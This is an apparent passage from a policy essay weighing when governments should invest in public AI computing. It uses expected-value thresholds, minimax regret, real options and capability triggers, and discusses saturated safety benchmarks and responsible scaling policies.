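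The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving before 2039 (a quarter of their 80%), while Metaculus users gave it a 50% chance by 2033, using a looser definition. If C is 30 and h is 50, the threshold is 17%, so a government should invest whichever group it believes. If h is 100, the threshold is 23%, and the decision depends on which group it believes. Better forecasts are worth paying for only when the threshold falls between the competing estimates.

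B should also include only what would not have happened anyway. If companies would have done 60% of the work themselves, the benefit that public money adds falls from 200 to 80 and the added harm from 50 to 20, but the treasury still loses 30 if AI does not arrive. The threshold therefore rises from 17% to 33%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model, so estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody knows the effects of a policy any better, and that sometimes nobody knows whether it would help or hurt.

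They are right that no government could fill in this table with real figures, but the formula is still useful for finding where two people disagree. Moving h from 50 to 180 raises the threshold from 17% to 60%, a wider gap than the one between the two groups of forecasters. People arguing about whether to hurry usually focus on p, and much less effort has gone into estimating h.

### Deciding without a probability

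Planning specialists call uncertainty deep when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model that would produce them. One rule they use is to consider how much they would regret each option under each possible outcome, then choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

With B at 200, h at 50 and C at 30, a government that did not invest would regret losing 150 if AI arrived. A government that invested would regret wasting at most 30, so the rule recommends investing. With h at 180, a government that did not invest would regret losing only 20, which is less than 30, so the rule recommends staying out.

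The asymmetry argument, stated precisely, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. With two options and two outcomes, this rule always gives the same answer as assuming that each outcome has a 50% probability. Someone who says "we can't know the odds, but missing out would be worse" is therefore assuming a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives. That may be reasonable for 2040, but it is a bold assumption for 2028.

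Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for policies that do fairly well in many futures, such as hiring technical experts into government and building the ability to test models, since neither depends on a particular date or kind of AI. They also want steady support for AI research, training and computing infrastructure regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. This argument is convincing for research groups, which take years to build and fall apart quickly, but less so for chips, which a government can buy later for less.

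### What a year of waiting is worth

The calculation so far assumes a choice between investing now and never, but a government can also decide next year. Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option, by analogy with the financial contracts that let people buy shares at a future date. This option has a value of its own, and a government gives up the option by investing today. *Radical Optionality* and Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* treat keeping such choices open as the main aim of AI policy.

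Waiting is worthwhile if what a government learns is worth more than what it loses by being late. Suppose p is 40%, with B, h and C at 200, 50 and 30 as before. A year's wait has a one in five chance of showing clearly whether very capable AI is coming, and it costs a fifth of the net benefit if it is. A government could also spend 5 of the 30 now on a site with permits and a grid connection, and buy the chips a year later. Most of the delay is then already over, so suppose it loses only 4% of the benefit. The invented numbers give these expected values:

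| Strategy | Expected gain if AI arrives | Expected waste if it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest everything now | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 48 | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Prepare the site now, decide on chips in a year | 57.6 | 15 | 42.6 |

Waiting without preparing does worst, because investors would learn too little in a year to make up for the delay. Preparing the site does about as well as investing everything and puts much less money at risk in the first year. If there were an even chance of settling the question within the year, preparation would be worth 47 and would clearly be the best choice.

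A real site would also keep its value if very capable AI never came, whereas chips would not, and chips get cheaper every year. Clifford's plan notes that a 20-fold expansion of public computing need not cost 20 times as much. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, it will grow about 7.6-fold in five years, so a system 20 times as large would cost only about 2.6 times as much. But researchers who have to wait until 2030 for their chips lose the work they would have done before then, and the same argument for waiting will apply in 2030.

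It is hard to say how much can be learned by waiting a year. The past year showed that better test scores do eventually carry over to freelance work, which was in serious doubt in 2025, but it did not show when AI will be able to run a ministry. Waiting is also risky for regulators. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible laws take years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably finish too late.

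### Triggers and how they fail

A government that waits to invest needs a way to decide when to stop waiting. It can set a trigger, which is a step agreed in advance and taken when a measurement crosses a line. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or once it does more than half of AI research. AI companies already use triggers for safety. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, tying stricter precautions to levels of capability, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

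A trigger for investment must come early enough for the investment to be ready when it is needed. Suppose a government wants a data centre open when models reach a 50% time horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, and the centre takes two years to build. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about 48-fold in that time, so construction should start when it reaches 3.5 hours. GPT-5 reached that level in 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, construction can wait until it reaches about 15.5 hours. The government therefore still has to choose a forecast to set the trigger.

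The tests may also stop working just when they are needed. A test can show that a model has not crossed a capability threshold only if the model fails part of the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member's personal view, describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used tests to rule out a dangerous level of research ability in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They may well have been right, but outsiders have little reason to accept an AI company's poll of its own staff as a safety test.

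Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. According to the same post, having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Models may master the tasks before the test is finished. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the suite METR had enlarged a month earlier as nearly saturated. A harder test costs very little compared with a data centre, so a government planning to spend billions based on these measurements could easily pay for better ones.

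Even when a test works, people sometimes can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest for software has the same problem. By April 2026 models could complete some coding jobs that take a person weeks, but whether that counts as completing "multiweek" projects depends on how many such jobs they must complete and how reliably.

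Other triggers become poor measures over time. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The two figures are not fully comparable, since a final run is a small part of what a developer spends, but Winter and Bullock are right that a legislature could not have kept up. They would let an agency update such definitions, which would somewhat weaken democratic control.

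Finally, people may do nothing when a trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and a series of tests that were expected to stay hard for it, but no single milestone has changed policy much. They therefore advise against automatic "trip wires" and would use the measurements to organise regular reviews. Regular reviews avoid a foolish automatic response, but they let officials postpone the decision each time.

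Decision-makers can at least agree beforehand what to do if a test is inconclusive. If the rule is to act when the test shows an ability, a saturated or ambiguous test leads to no action, but it does lead to action if the rule is to carry on only while the test rules the ability out. Anthropic has followed the second rule in unclear cases by adding safeguards. That rule suits precautions such as tighter security, which cost little if the alarm was false and can be relaxed later. It would be a poor rule for spending, because an unclear result would commit a government to billions of dollars of chips that it could not return.
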